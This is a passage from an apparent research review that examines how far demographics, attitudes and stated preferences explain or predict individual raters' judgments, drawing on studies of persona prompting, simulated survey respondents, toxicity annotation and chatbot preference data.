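Hu and Collier explained 72% of the variance in how 2,728 Americans reported voting in the 2012 presidential election. However, their regression used political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Someone's opinion of the president's record, for example, strongly predicts how they will vote but isn't a demographic characteristic.

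Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, tested how well demographics alone predict votes and party affiliation in American election surveys from 1952 to 2020. They fitted their models to 80% of the respondents in each survey and predicted the answers of the other 20%. Age, gender, race, education and income correctly predicted 63.9% of votes for the two main parties and 63.4% of party affiliations. Adding characteristics such as religion, marital status and employment raised these figures to 67.4% and 67.2%. Demographics didn't become better predictors over the decades, despite the common belief that American social groups have sorted themselves into opposing parties.

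We can roughly convert these accuracies into shares of variance by assuming that the two parties receive equal numbers of votes and that the model makes equally many mistakes in each direction. At 63.9% accuracy, the model's best guesses explain (2 × 0.639 − 1)² ≈ 8% of the variance, and at 67.4% they explain about 12%. Using its probabilities instead would raise these shares somewhat. By the same formula, explaining 72% would require an accuracy of about 92%. Most of the predictability in Hu and Collier's regression therefore seems to come from attitudes and behaviour.

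Groups can differ widely even when shares are this small. If a minority makes up 10% of voters, and 90% of its members vote for one party compared with 46% of everyone else, minority membership explains only about 7% of the variance in votes.

### How much persona prompting can recover

Persona prompting gives a language model a description of the rater, which can improve its predictions only as far as the rater's characteristics are related to the ratings. Hu and Collier tested it with six models on 600 instances from each of four annotation datasets, in which the raters' recorded characteristics explained between 3% and 20% of the variance. They compared the models' predictions of individual ratings with and without the description. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, adding the description changed R² by no more than 0.04, and often lowered it.

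The exception was Llama-2-70b on annWithAttitudes, where R² rose from 0.17 to 0.40. Information about the raters can't explain this increase, because their characteristics explained only 3% of the variance in this sample. Perhaps the longer prompt made the task clearer.

Average errors improved more often than R² did. On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, for example, a description of the rater reduced the average error of the model Tulu-2-dpo-70b from 1.16 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale, but R² stayed at 0.15. Hu and Collier calculated R² by regressing human ratings on the model's predictions, so it doesn't change if all the predictions shift by the same amount. The description probably corrected the model's tendency to rate comments too high or too low without improving its predictions of how raters differ.

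The models did better on survey questions for which people's characteristics were more informative about their answers. Hu and Collier used 21 questions from the 2012 election survey, 600 respondents and two sets of characteristics. For each of the 42 combinations of question and set, they fitted a regression to the respondents' answers, then asked the models to predict those answers from the same characteristics without any training on the answers. The variance explained by the models' predictions rose roughly linearly with the variance explained by the regression.

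Hu and Collier report that Tulu-2-dpo-70b's predictions captured 81% of the variance the regression could explain. If the regression explains 60% of the total variance in people's answers, the predictions capture about 49% of the total and leave more than half unexplained. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, as it does for most annotation datasets, the models' predictions often explained almost none.

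A demographic prompt may also produce too little variation between groups. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) found that accuracy varied considerably between demographic groups of human fact-checkers but hardly varied between groups of simulated fact-checkers with detailed demographic profiles. Some of the human variation could be due to chance, particularly in small groups.

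### Interviews against demographic profiles

If demographics reveal little about a person, a model may predict their answers better from a long account of their life and opinions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, and two weeks later they again answered the questions used in the test. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour.

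The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracies, with 0% set to the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and 100% set to the rate at which people agree with their own earlier answers.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers right | Accuracy divided by people's own consistency | Gain over the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
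| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Park and colleagues' original headline figure was 85% for simulations based on interviews, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) contrasts with about 70% for simulations based only on demographics. Both figures are accuracies divided by people's own consistency, as in the third column. In the latest version of Park and colleagues' study, demographic profiles beat always guessing the most common answer by only about one percentage point, so they are less informative than the 70% figure suggests.

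Better training doesn't seem to close the gap. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached 62.2% with demographics and 75.2% with interviews and survey answers. So the main limitation is probably the information in the profile, not the model's ability to use it.

Accuracy understates how much demographics explain. If 90% of one group and 60% of another give the same answer, that answer is the best guess for everyone, so knowing a person's group doesn't improve accuracy. Yet if the groups are equal in size, membership explains 12% of the variance in answers. A model's accuracy can also exceed people's own consistency. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time will repeat an earlier answer only 79% of the time, but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 88% of the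 time.

Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but they estimate that participants still stated the answer to about one question in ten in the interview. For about four in ten, the interview gave the model some basis for inferring the answer. Such inference is legitimate, but an interview on unrelated subjects would presumably help less. In five economic games with real money, even the full interview and survey answers didn't improve predictions.

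Demographic simulations can also exaggerate how much people's politics explain. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.57 in the simulated answers and 0.26 in the participants' own. Squaring these correlations suggests, very roughly, that ideology explains 32% of the variance in the simulated answers and 7% in the real ones. Adding interviews and survey answers to the simulations reduced the correlation to 0.38, which is still too high.

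### A less favourable test of detailed profiles

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a much smaller advantage for detailed profiles. They simulated individuals using each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulations with the same people in 19 new studies. These studies covered 164 outcomes, on topics ranging from political attitudes to luxury shopping.

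| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 characteristics, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the predictions were to the person's answers on the response scale. Random answers scored 0.629, so much of the accuracy requires no knowledge of the person. The difference in accuracy between the detailed and demographic profiles was not statistically significant. The detailed profiles had a clearer advantage in correlation, but the squared correlations were only about 0.04 for the detailed profiles and 0.02 for the demographic ones, which suggests that both explained very little of the variance between people.

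Peng and colleagues calculated each correlation across people, which measures how well the simulations predict who will give higher answers than others. They note that the original version of Park and colleagues' study calculated correlations across questions for each person, which can be high even if every simulation gives the same answers. For instance, most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, and a model can predict that without any information about the individual. In the latest version of Park and colleagues' study, demographic simulations reached a correlation of 0.73 for personality traits, but their average error was the same as that from predicting the sample average for everyone.

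The choice of questions may explain much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Earlier survey answers probably predict other survey answers better than they predict behaviour in a new experiment. Consistent with this, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.59 when it predicted people's answers in a German survey from their other answers in the same survey, although its correlations may not be calculated in the same way. Park and colleagues also used a newer model. They reproduced Peng and colleagues' finding that simulations based on demographics resemble a generic person more than the individual they are meant to represent, but found the opposite for simulations based on interviews and survey answers.

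### Which raters a model agrees with

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models that label texts without imitating anyone match some groups of raters better than others. The study compared three models' labels with those of each human rater on four tasks, two from POPQUORN and two on toxicity. Disagreement among the raters of a text was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with an individual rater. The rater's gender, race and education mattered much less.

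Part of this result is arithmetic. Disagreement among raters lowers the maximum share of them a model can agree with, regardless of who they are or why they disagree. If nine out of ten raters call a comment toxic, a model that gives the same label agrees with 90% of them. If the raters are evenly split, the model agrees with half of them whichever label it gives.

The demographic effects were also inconsistent. The models agreed more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters on one of the toxicity tasks. Brown and colleagues report the effects as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 apparently means no difference. If so, the largest effect would raise agreement from 60% to about 65%.

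Their results are evidence against a large, general bias in these models' labels, but they don't show that the groups judge texts alike. If the groups' differences cancel out across texts, a model's labels can match both groups' labels equally often even when the groups disagree strongly about individual texts.

Combining groups may also hide differences. Brown and colleagues compared White raters with all others. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, kept ethnic groups separate in the POPQUORN data and measured how far the labels of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were from each rater's. For offensiveness, this distance differed between Black and White raters by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. POPQUORN has so few Black raters that a few unusually strict or lenient ones could account for much of that difference.

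## Measured values and attitudes

A person's age or ethnicity may predict their ratings poorly because it is only a rough guide to what they believe. Suppose an attitude explains 20% of the variance in some ratings, and gender explains 10% of the variance in that attitude. If gender is related to the ratings only through the attitude, it explains 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of their variance, a tenth of what a researcher could explain by asking about the attitude directly.

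Researchers have asked raters about their values and attitudes, with some questions more closely related to the rating task than others. General values, such as empathy or respect for tradition, concern life as a whole. Task-related attitudes concern the subject of the ratings, such as whether hate speech harms its targets. Stated preferences about AI concern the product, such as how much a chatbot's accuracy matters. The R² values in Hu and Collier's table don't show how much attitudes explain beyond demographics, because the regressions added both at once.

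### Attitudes and toxicity ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social-media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing, and five were in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes.

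For the five anti-Black posts, the table shows how much of the variance in people's average ratings each characteristic explains by itself. These shares are calculated from the published correlations and group differences.

| Characteristic | Ratings from people who score higher | Share, "offensive" | Share, "racist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Lower | 26% | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | Higher | 20% | 28% |
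| Support for free offensive speech | Lower | 16% | 22% |
| Altruism | Higher | 14% | 19% |
| Conservative politics | Lower | 14% | 19% |
| Empathy | Higher | 8% | 8% |
| Traditionalism | Lower | 4% | 6% |
| Belief in "correct" English | Lower | 2% | 3% |
| Gender | Higher for women | 2% | 3% |
| Race | Higher for Black than White raters | 1% | Not significant |

Everyone rated the same posts, so all of this variance is disagreement between raters. The attitudes closest to the task explain about ten times as much of it as gender does. These attitudes overlap with politics and with one another, so their shares can't be added. But a regression always explains at least as much as its best single predictor does alone, so adding racist beliefs to a regression on politics would raise the explained share for "racist" ratings from 19% to at least 33%.

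These shares are higher than they would be for single ratings, because averaging over five posts removes much of the noise. If one person's ratings of two such posts correlate at 0.3, a scale that explains 33% of the variance in averages explains roughly 15% in single ratings (0.33 × (1 + 4 × 0.3) / 5). That would still be large compared with the demographic effects in earlier sections.

The same attitudes explained much less of the variance in ratings of the other posts. Racist beliefs explained 0.8% of the variance in how racist people found the AAE posts, and no attitude was significantly related to how offensive they found them. Traditionalism was the best predictor of ratings for posts with swearing, explaining about 6% of the variance. So no single attitude seems to make people strict about every kind of post.

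In a second study, Sap and colleagues used a more typical dataset, in which 173 people rated 571 posts and each post received six ratings. The study measured each attitude with a single question, the one that had correlated best with the ratings in the first study. People with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a coefficient of −0.131), but they tended to rate AAE posts as more offensive (+0.133, just short of significance).

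Hu and Collier's annWithAttitudes data appear to come from this second study. Demographics and attitudes together explained only about 10% of the disagreement there (marginal R² = 0.045). But the regression gave each attitude a single coefficient for all posts, so opposite effects on anti-Black and AAE posts would largely cancel out. The one-question measures are also less reliable than full scales. Attitudes therefore probably explain more of the disagreement in these data than the 10% suggests, though nobody has calculated how much more.

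### When the questionnaire repeats the task

The strongest results in the first study are partly circular. The racist-beliefs scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts they rated claimed that "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that claim in a questionnaire is unlikely to call it racist in a post, so the correlation is partly between two expressions of the same opinion. Rating the posts first may have strengthened the correlation, because participants who had just rated them as harmless might have wanted their later answers to seem consistent.

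A circular scale can still be useful to a developer who only wants to predict ratings, because asking people nearly the same question in advance will predict their ratings well. But it explains little about why people disagree. The altruism and empathy scales are more informative about that because they don't mention race, yet they explained 19% and 8% of the variance in "racist" ratings. Even so, some people may be keener than others to appear caring, which would affect both their questionnaire answers and their ratings.

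*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* has a similar problem with overlap. The researchers recruited 43 crowdworkers in the UK to relabel 1,600 posts for sexism and misogyny. They measured three attitudes with short scales from social psychology: authoritarianism, social dominance (support for hierarchies between groups) and hostile neosexism, which includes denying that women still face discrimination. The neosexism scale comes close to measuring what people count as sexism.

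Compared with people who had moderate scores, those high in neosexism had 0.21 times the odds of calling a post sexist, and those high in social dominance had 0.18 times the odds. People high in authoritarianism had 13.6 times the odds. The paper suggests that authoritarian people hold more protective, traditional views of women, which might make them quicker to object. But people with very high authoritarianism scores didn't differ significantly from those with moderate scores, so this explanation is uncertain.

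The effects of all three attitudes remained significant after correction for multiple tests (corrected p = 0.039 for each), while the effect of gender did not (corrected p = 0.073). These p-values are close, so this is weak evidence that attitudes matter more than gender. The estimates are also extremely imprecise, as expected from a regression with eight coefficients and only 42 usable raters. The 95% interval for the odds ratio for high authoritarianism runs from about 2 to 89. Agreement between the raters was close to chance (Krippendorff's α = 0.02), so some of them may have labelled carelessly.

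To test whether descriptions of the raters improved predictions of individual labels, the researchers fine-tuned four language models with and without a short description of each rater's demographics and attitudes. With descriptions, the score of Flan-T5, the best model without them, rose from 63.8 to 65.8 on a 100-point accuracy measure, a gain about the size of the margin of error. Scores for the other three models fell, by about 7 points in two cases. Because each description combined demographics with attitudes, the test can't show what attitudes add to demographics. The researchers also didn't report how much variance the attitudes explained.

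### Moral values and empathy

Moral values are less closely related to the rating task, so circularity is less of a concern. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, who built the D3CODE dataset, studied them with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about values such as harm, authority and purity. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* summarises their 2024 finding that cultures differ in what they find offensive, but that individual moral values also have a significant influence.

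In a dataset as large as D3CODE, a correlation of 0.03 between a moral value and people's average ratings would be significant at the 5% level but explain less than 0.1% of the variance. The finding therefore doesn't show whether moral values explain much beyond what country, age and gender explain. Critics have also objected that the questionnaire's answers don't always agree when they are meant to measure the same moral value. This unreliability would make the values look less important than they are.

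Empathy might matter more when people judge personal advice. In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) analysed more than 1,300 comparisons between chatbot answers to emotional dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you have none to spare. About 200 people in the UK and the US made the comparisons and completed the Basic Empathy Scale, which measures cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and affective empathy (sharing those feelings).

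The researchers split the participants at the median empathy score and ranked nine models separately for each half. Llama-3-70b came first or second among people with high empathy, although it was fifth overall, while Qwen1.5-110B came first or second among those with low empathy. Participants described Llama's answers as emotionally intelligent in 82% of evaluations and Qwen's in 58%. Llama used fewer emotional words than any other model, but nearly half of one example answer acknowledged the person's feelings before giving advice.

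Women scored higher than men on both kinds of empathy, but gender explained only about 2% of the variance in cognitive empathy and 4% in affective empathy. So if empathy influences which advice people prefer, gender is a very poor substitute for measuring it.

It is less clear whether empathy has that influence. Eight models were compared with a fixed reference model, which leaves roughly 160 comparisons per model, with 80 in each half of the sample. The standard error of a win rate would then be about 6 percentage points, enough to move a model several places in the ranking. Wang and colleagues don't report how much empathy or demographics explain, or test whether empathy adds anything to gender and country.

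The comparison between countries may even count against their explanation. They argue that groups with more empathy, such as women and UK participants, ranked Llama higher and Qwen lower. But in their own table, the UK participants had lower empathy scores than the Americans. With only 26 Americans in the sample, the country difference could easily be due to chance.

### What people say they want from AI

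PRISM's participants rated the importance of several qualities in AI answers before they talked to any chatbot. They moved a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree" for statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses", and the software recorded a score from 0 to 100. After each conversation, they also rated how much the same qualities had mattered when they chose their favourite answer. The figures below come from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 1,396 of the participants.

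| Quality | Stated importance, mean | Standard deviation | Importance as a reason for choosing, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 90 | 14 | 83 |
| Factual and informative | 89 | 16 | 79 |
| Well written | 87 | 16 | 83 |
| Safe | 81 | 25 | 72 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76 | 20 | 66 |
| Creative | 70 | 22 | 62 |
| Reflects my values | 54 | 26 | 67 |

Almost everyone wanted factual answers, so that question barely separates raters and is nearly useless for explaining their disagreement. People differed much more about whether an AI should reflect their values, but that question doesn't measure what those values are. Two people who both answer 90 may want opposite things from a chatbot's reply about abortion.

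Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these stated preferences and the ratings people gave the same qualities after their conversations. They suggest that the choice of topic, the models or the design of the task might have interfered. Another likely reason is that people rated these qualities only for their favourite answer, which was usually good on most of them, so the scores had little room to differ.

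The sliders also restricted people to qualities the researchers had chosen. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, instead analysed answers to an open question, for which all 1,500 PRISM participants had written a few sentences of instructions for an imaginary AI. One researcher coded every answer for about 50 values, and a second coder checked 10% of the answers. The two coders agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.49), so some apparent differences between people are differences in coding.

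Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Every other value was below 25%, including warmth or support (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%). These percentages are compatible with the high slider scores for factual answers, because people may not mention things they take for granted.

People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and others wanted unpopular facts without "political correctness". An answer about a disputed subject could easily satisfy one of these groups and annoy another. Other requests directly contradicted each other. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour and 23% against.

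### Do demographics predict the requests?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran regressions to see which groups asked for what. They don't report R², so the last column below gives the approximate share of variance that each coefficient explains, calculated by dividing the coefficient by its standard error, squaring the result, and dividing by the number of people. The differences are in percentage points and are adjusted for the other characteristics in the regression.

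| Group | Request | Difference from others | Approximate share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Warmth or support | −12.5 | 1.8% |
| People with a graduate degree | Careful, critical thinking | +11.9 | 1.0% |
| People from Germanic Europe | Careful, critical thinking | +21.4 | 1.0% |
| People from Nordic countries | Customisation | +19.2 | 0.9% |
| People from Latin America | Truthfulness | −13.3 | 0.5% |

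Some of these gaps are large. Only 12% of all participants asked for customisation, so a 19-point difference would mean that Nordic participants asked for it more than twice as often as most people. The gap explains little of the overall variance because there were few Nordic participants.

On this evidence, demographics do not predict well what people want from AI. Even these shares are probably too high, because the researchers used the same data to select the characteristics and to estimate their effects, which favours characteristics that happened to fit this sample. They describe the analysis as exploratory and warn that the differences might disappear if someone asked about each value directly.

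### What people reward

Chen and colleagues tested whether PRISM participants gave higher ratings to answers with the qualities they said mattered to them. They compared each of 29,347 answers only with other answers to the same message from the same person, so differences in topic or in raters' strictness couldn't affect the result.

The analysis began with features of the text that a computer can count. For example, the number of figures and names per 100 words served as a proxy for factuality, and cautious phrases as a proxy for safety. Raters who placed more importance on a quality than others did rewarded the matching feature barely more. The extra reward averaged 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08.

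The features may have been the problem, however. Participants didn't find answers with more figures and names noticeably more factual, or answers with more cautious phrases safer. So the researchers instead calculated how factual, safe or creative other participants had found each model's answers. People who gave a quality higher priority did favour models that others had rated higher on it, by 0.93 points for each standard deviation of priority. When the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities, the average effect disappeared.

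Stated preferences therefore contain a little information about what people reward. An effect of about one point is small compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers to a message. A model's reputation is also an average over many answers, so it can't show whether people recognised the quality in the particular answer they were rating.

Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature the researchers measured. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives received 5.6 more points, after adjusting for its other features and the model that wrote it. The corresponding figure for relevance to the participant's message, the proxy for helpfulness, was 3.7 points. The survey asked about helpfulness but not length, though some participants mentioned length in their written comments. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier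 conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. The priorities participants gave the seven surveyed qualities didn't predict how much credit they gave for length.

### Wrong questions or a loose connection?

Researchers may have measured the wrong values. The comments about length suggest this, as do the toxicity studies, in which racist beliefs helped predict ratings of anti-Black posts and traditionalism helped predict ratings of swearing. Survey questions about length, tone and willingness to discuss controversial subjects might predict ratings of chatbots better than questions about abstract qualities.

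The other reading is that general values don't determine particular choices, however well researchers measure them. People can agree that truth matters and still disagree about which answer is true. In a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 12 responses with factual claims, and nine of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had preferred the answer with the most mistakes. These participants may have valued accuracy as much as anyone but been unable to spot the errors. Preferences also change with the situation. Chen and colleagues found that longer answers earned a bigger reward in conversations about controversial subjects.

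Both readings are probably partly right, but asking better questions seems unlikely to help much with ratings like PRISM's. Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time.

| Change to the prediction method | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities | −0.23 to +0.02 |
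| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Use a better shared model with no personal information | +1.11 |

Adding demographics made the predictions worse, presumably because the model learned patterns that didn't hold for new people. Adding comments improved the predictions slightly. The researchers' automatic coding detected only about a fifth of the requests for shorter or longer answers, so a direct question about length might work better.

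The small gains are compatible with real differences in what people want. The researchers estimated that people differ consistently in how much they reward length, with a standard deviation about three-quarters as large as the average reward. But a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate an individual's preference reliably. Estimates from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02, and simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected even if the differences between people are real.

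Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the two readings. Researchers would ask people about the same property in both abstract and concrete terms, then show them answers that deliberately differ in that property. If the concrete questions predicted people's choices much better, the problem would lie in the usual surveys. To limit circularity, researchers could ask the questions days before the ratings and use examples that don't resemble the items people will judge.

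## Predicting raters the model has never seen

A regression's R² measures how well demographics fit ratings that researchers already have. Predicting new ratings is a stricter test, because patterns that arose by chance in one sample usually don't recur in the next. The result depends on whether the items or the raters are new. Researchers often hold back some of the items, so the model has to predict how raters it has already seen will judge new texts. They can also hold back every rating from some of the raters, which is the only way to test whether the model has learned about a group or just about the individuals in its training data.

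### When a profile works like a name

Suppose a dataset contains a single Black man in his early forties with a graduate degree, and he is unusually strict. A model trained on 40 of his ratings will associate his profile with strictness and predict his next ten ratings well. The model has learned only about him, though its accuracy may make it look as if it has learned how Black men of his age and education judge texts. The next man with the same profile could be lenient.

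This can make demographics look far more informative than they are. With the invented shares used earlier (0.10 for strictness, 0.20 for rater-by-item differences and 0.02 for demographics), a model tested on raters from its training data could explain up to 30% of the variance by using their unique profiles to identify them. With new raters, demographics could add no more than 2%.

Unique profiles are common even when researchers record only a few characteristics. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* lists 177 combinations of gender, race, age, occupation and education among the 262 people who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN. At least 92 of these raters therefore have a profile that nobody else shares.

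### Familiar raters and new ones

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test. They combined five datasets, with 2,614 American raters, 21,632 texts and 147,297 ratings. The last two columns of the table show how they divided the raters to test the model on new people. They used the remaining raters to tune the training.

| Judgment | Texts | Raters | Ratings | Training raters | New raters in the test |
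|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 182 | 53 |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 183 | 53 |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 354 | 102 |
| Safety (DICES-350) | 350 | 104 | 36,050 | 86 | 25 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 1,036 | 297 |

The safety figures are inconsistent because the split covers 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Google had removed for poor work.

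The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, to predict the rating that a particular person gave a text. One version received only the text. A second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an ID number for the rater, and a fourth received all of this information. They trained each version 30 times from different random starting points.

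They scored the predictions by macro-averaged F1. For each possible rating, F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts that rating with how often it predicts that rating when a rater gave it. Macro-averaging gives each possible rating equal weight, so a model gains little by always predicting the most common one.

When the texts were new but the raters were familiar, demographics improved the predictions slightly in all five tasks. Rater IDs improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. The model with IDs was also better at predicting the spread of ratings on texts that divided people.

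When the raters were new, adding demographics to the text barely improved predictions. Adding IDs didn't help either, as expected, because the model can't tell anything about a rater from an ID it has never seen. Orlikowski and colleagues plot the fine-tuned models' scores but don't list them. They do give a number for persona prompting without fine-tuning: demographics clearly helped the 8B model only with politeness, by about 3 points on a 100-point F1 scale.

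### Rare and common profiles

To find out why demographics helped with familiar raters but not with new ones, Orlikowski and colleagues compared familiar raters who had a unique demographic profile with those who had one of the most common profiles. Demographics improved predictions most for raters with unique profiles and brought no consistent or substantial gain for those with common ones. We would expect this if the model was using profiles to identify individual raters, because a profile shared by 17 people can't identify any one of them.

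A weakness of the comparison is that in four of the five datasets, the ten most common profiles all belong to White raters. If White raters make up most of the sample, a model that sees only the text will learn something close to their average judgment. Adding demographics would then improve predictions for them only a little, even if the model given demographics had learned real differences between groups. The researchers also suggest that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly.

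The test on new raters makes both alternatives less likely. A model that had learned how Black or Asian raters differ from White raters should have predicted the ratings of new Black and Asian raters better, provided it had enough examples.

### Adding groups to individuals

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) earlier studied whether demographics improve a model's predictions once it has some of a person's own ratings. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

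They took 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' data and reduced each rating to "toxic" or "not toxic". Their basic model processes every comment with the same language model, then passes the result to a separate output layer for each rater. A second version inserts a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group. A third keeps the group layers but assigns people to them at random, to control for any benefit from a larger network.

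| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Ages 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Ages 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Ages 35–44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| People with a doctorate | 61.9 | 63.8 | 63.3 |

The scores are macro-averaged F1, multiplied by 100. None of the differences between the versions is statistically significant, and shuffled groups did about as well as real ones. Only 23 people were non-binary, so the scores for that group are very noisy.

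Knowing a person's group didn't measurably improve the model's predictions, even though the model had only about 17 ratings from a typical person to train on. But it was trained on ratings from every test rater, so the experiment can't show whether demographics would help with somebody who hasn't rated anything yet. The experiment also used one characteristic at a time, so it would have missed any effect specific to a combination of characteristics, such as being a young man without a degree.

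### Studies in which demographics helped

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) used the same toxicity data and reported clear gains from demographics. Its system lets a moderator choose a "jury" of raters, for example six women and six men, and predicts the jury's verdict on a comment by predicting individual ratings. On the scale from 0 to 4, a model given only the comment was wrong by 0.90 points on average. Adding demographics, politics, parenthood and the importance of religion reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's identity as well reduced it to 0.61.

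Adding group characteristics therefore produced about a third of the total improvement. But the test used new comments from raters who were also in the training data, so the model could have recognised some of them from their profiles. Gordon and colleagues also didn't test a version with identities but no group characteristics. If that version had also reached 0.61, the group characteristics would have added nothing beyond the identities.

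*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) seems to contradict the finding that rater IDs are more useful than demographics. Its demographic descriptions include political stance and the importance of religion, and its survey answers cover people's online habits and their opinions and experiences of toxic content.

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
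| Comment and ID | 0.92 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Comment, demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

The original data didn't include rater IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each unique set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one rater, so an ID contains nearly the same information as a full profile. The profile helped and the ID didn't, probably because the model was bad at using arbitrary numbers, as the researchers suggest. Gordon and colleagues got a large benefit from identities using a different kind of network on the same data.

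The near-unique profiles also make the best result suspect. The researchers held back about 5% of the comments for the test, so the model had probably trained on most of each test rater's 20 ratings. If the errors keep roughly the same distribution, the fall in error from 0.88 to 0.69 means that the profile explains about 38% of the variance the comment left unexplained. Hu and Collier's regression on these data attributed only about 14% of the disagreement to demographics, attitudes and behaviour together. Interactions between characteristics could explain part of the gap, but it is at least as likely that the model recognised individual raters.

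A model given only a rater's race, social-media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem also reached an error of 0.79. Recognizing individual raters can't easily explain this result, because on average about 31 raters apparently shared each combination of answers. This suggests that some group patterns are real, although one of the three characteristics is an attitude closely related to the task.

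However, the size of the gain is uncertain. Models given the comment and only the rater's gender, education or political leaning had an error of about 1.0, worse than the 0.88 for the comment alone. An uninformative characteristic should leave the error roughly unchanged, so the error may vary between training runs by as much as the whole gain from demographics.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* describes a network made up of several small subnetworks, or "experts". For each prediction, it selects two or three of them based on the text and the rater's identity and demographics. On the toxicity data, it had a lower error than every competing model in every demographic group. On the DICES safety data, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

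The researchers held back texts for testing but let the same raters appear in both the training and test sets. About 40% of raters did so for toxicity, and 85 to 92% did for the other tasks. The toxicity result is therefore the most promising for predicting unseen raters, but the paper doesn't report errors separately for new and familiar raters. One competing model used raters' identities without demographics, but it also had a different design, so its higher error may have nothing to do with the missing demographics. Shuffling the demographics within the new network, as in the 2023 study, would have been a cleaner comparison.

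| Study | Were the test raters new? | Was there a version with IDs but no demographics? | Result of adding demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | No | No | Error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | No | Yes, but each ID stood for a profile | Error fell from 0.88 to 0.79 |
| Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) | No | Yes | No significant gain over individual layers |
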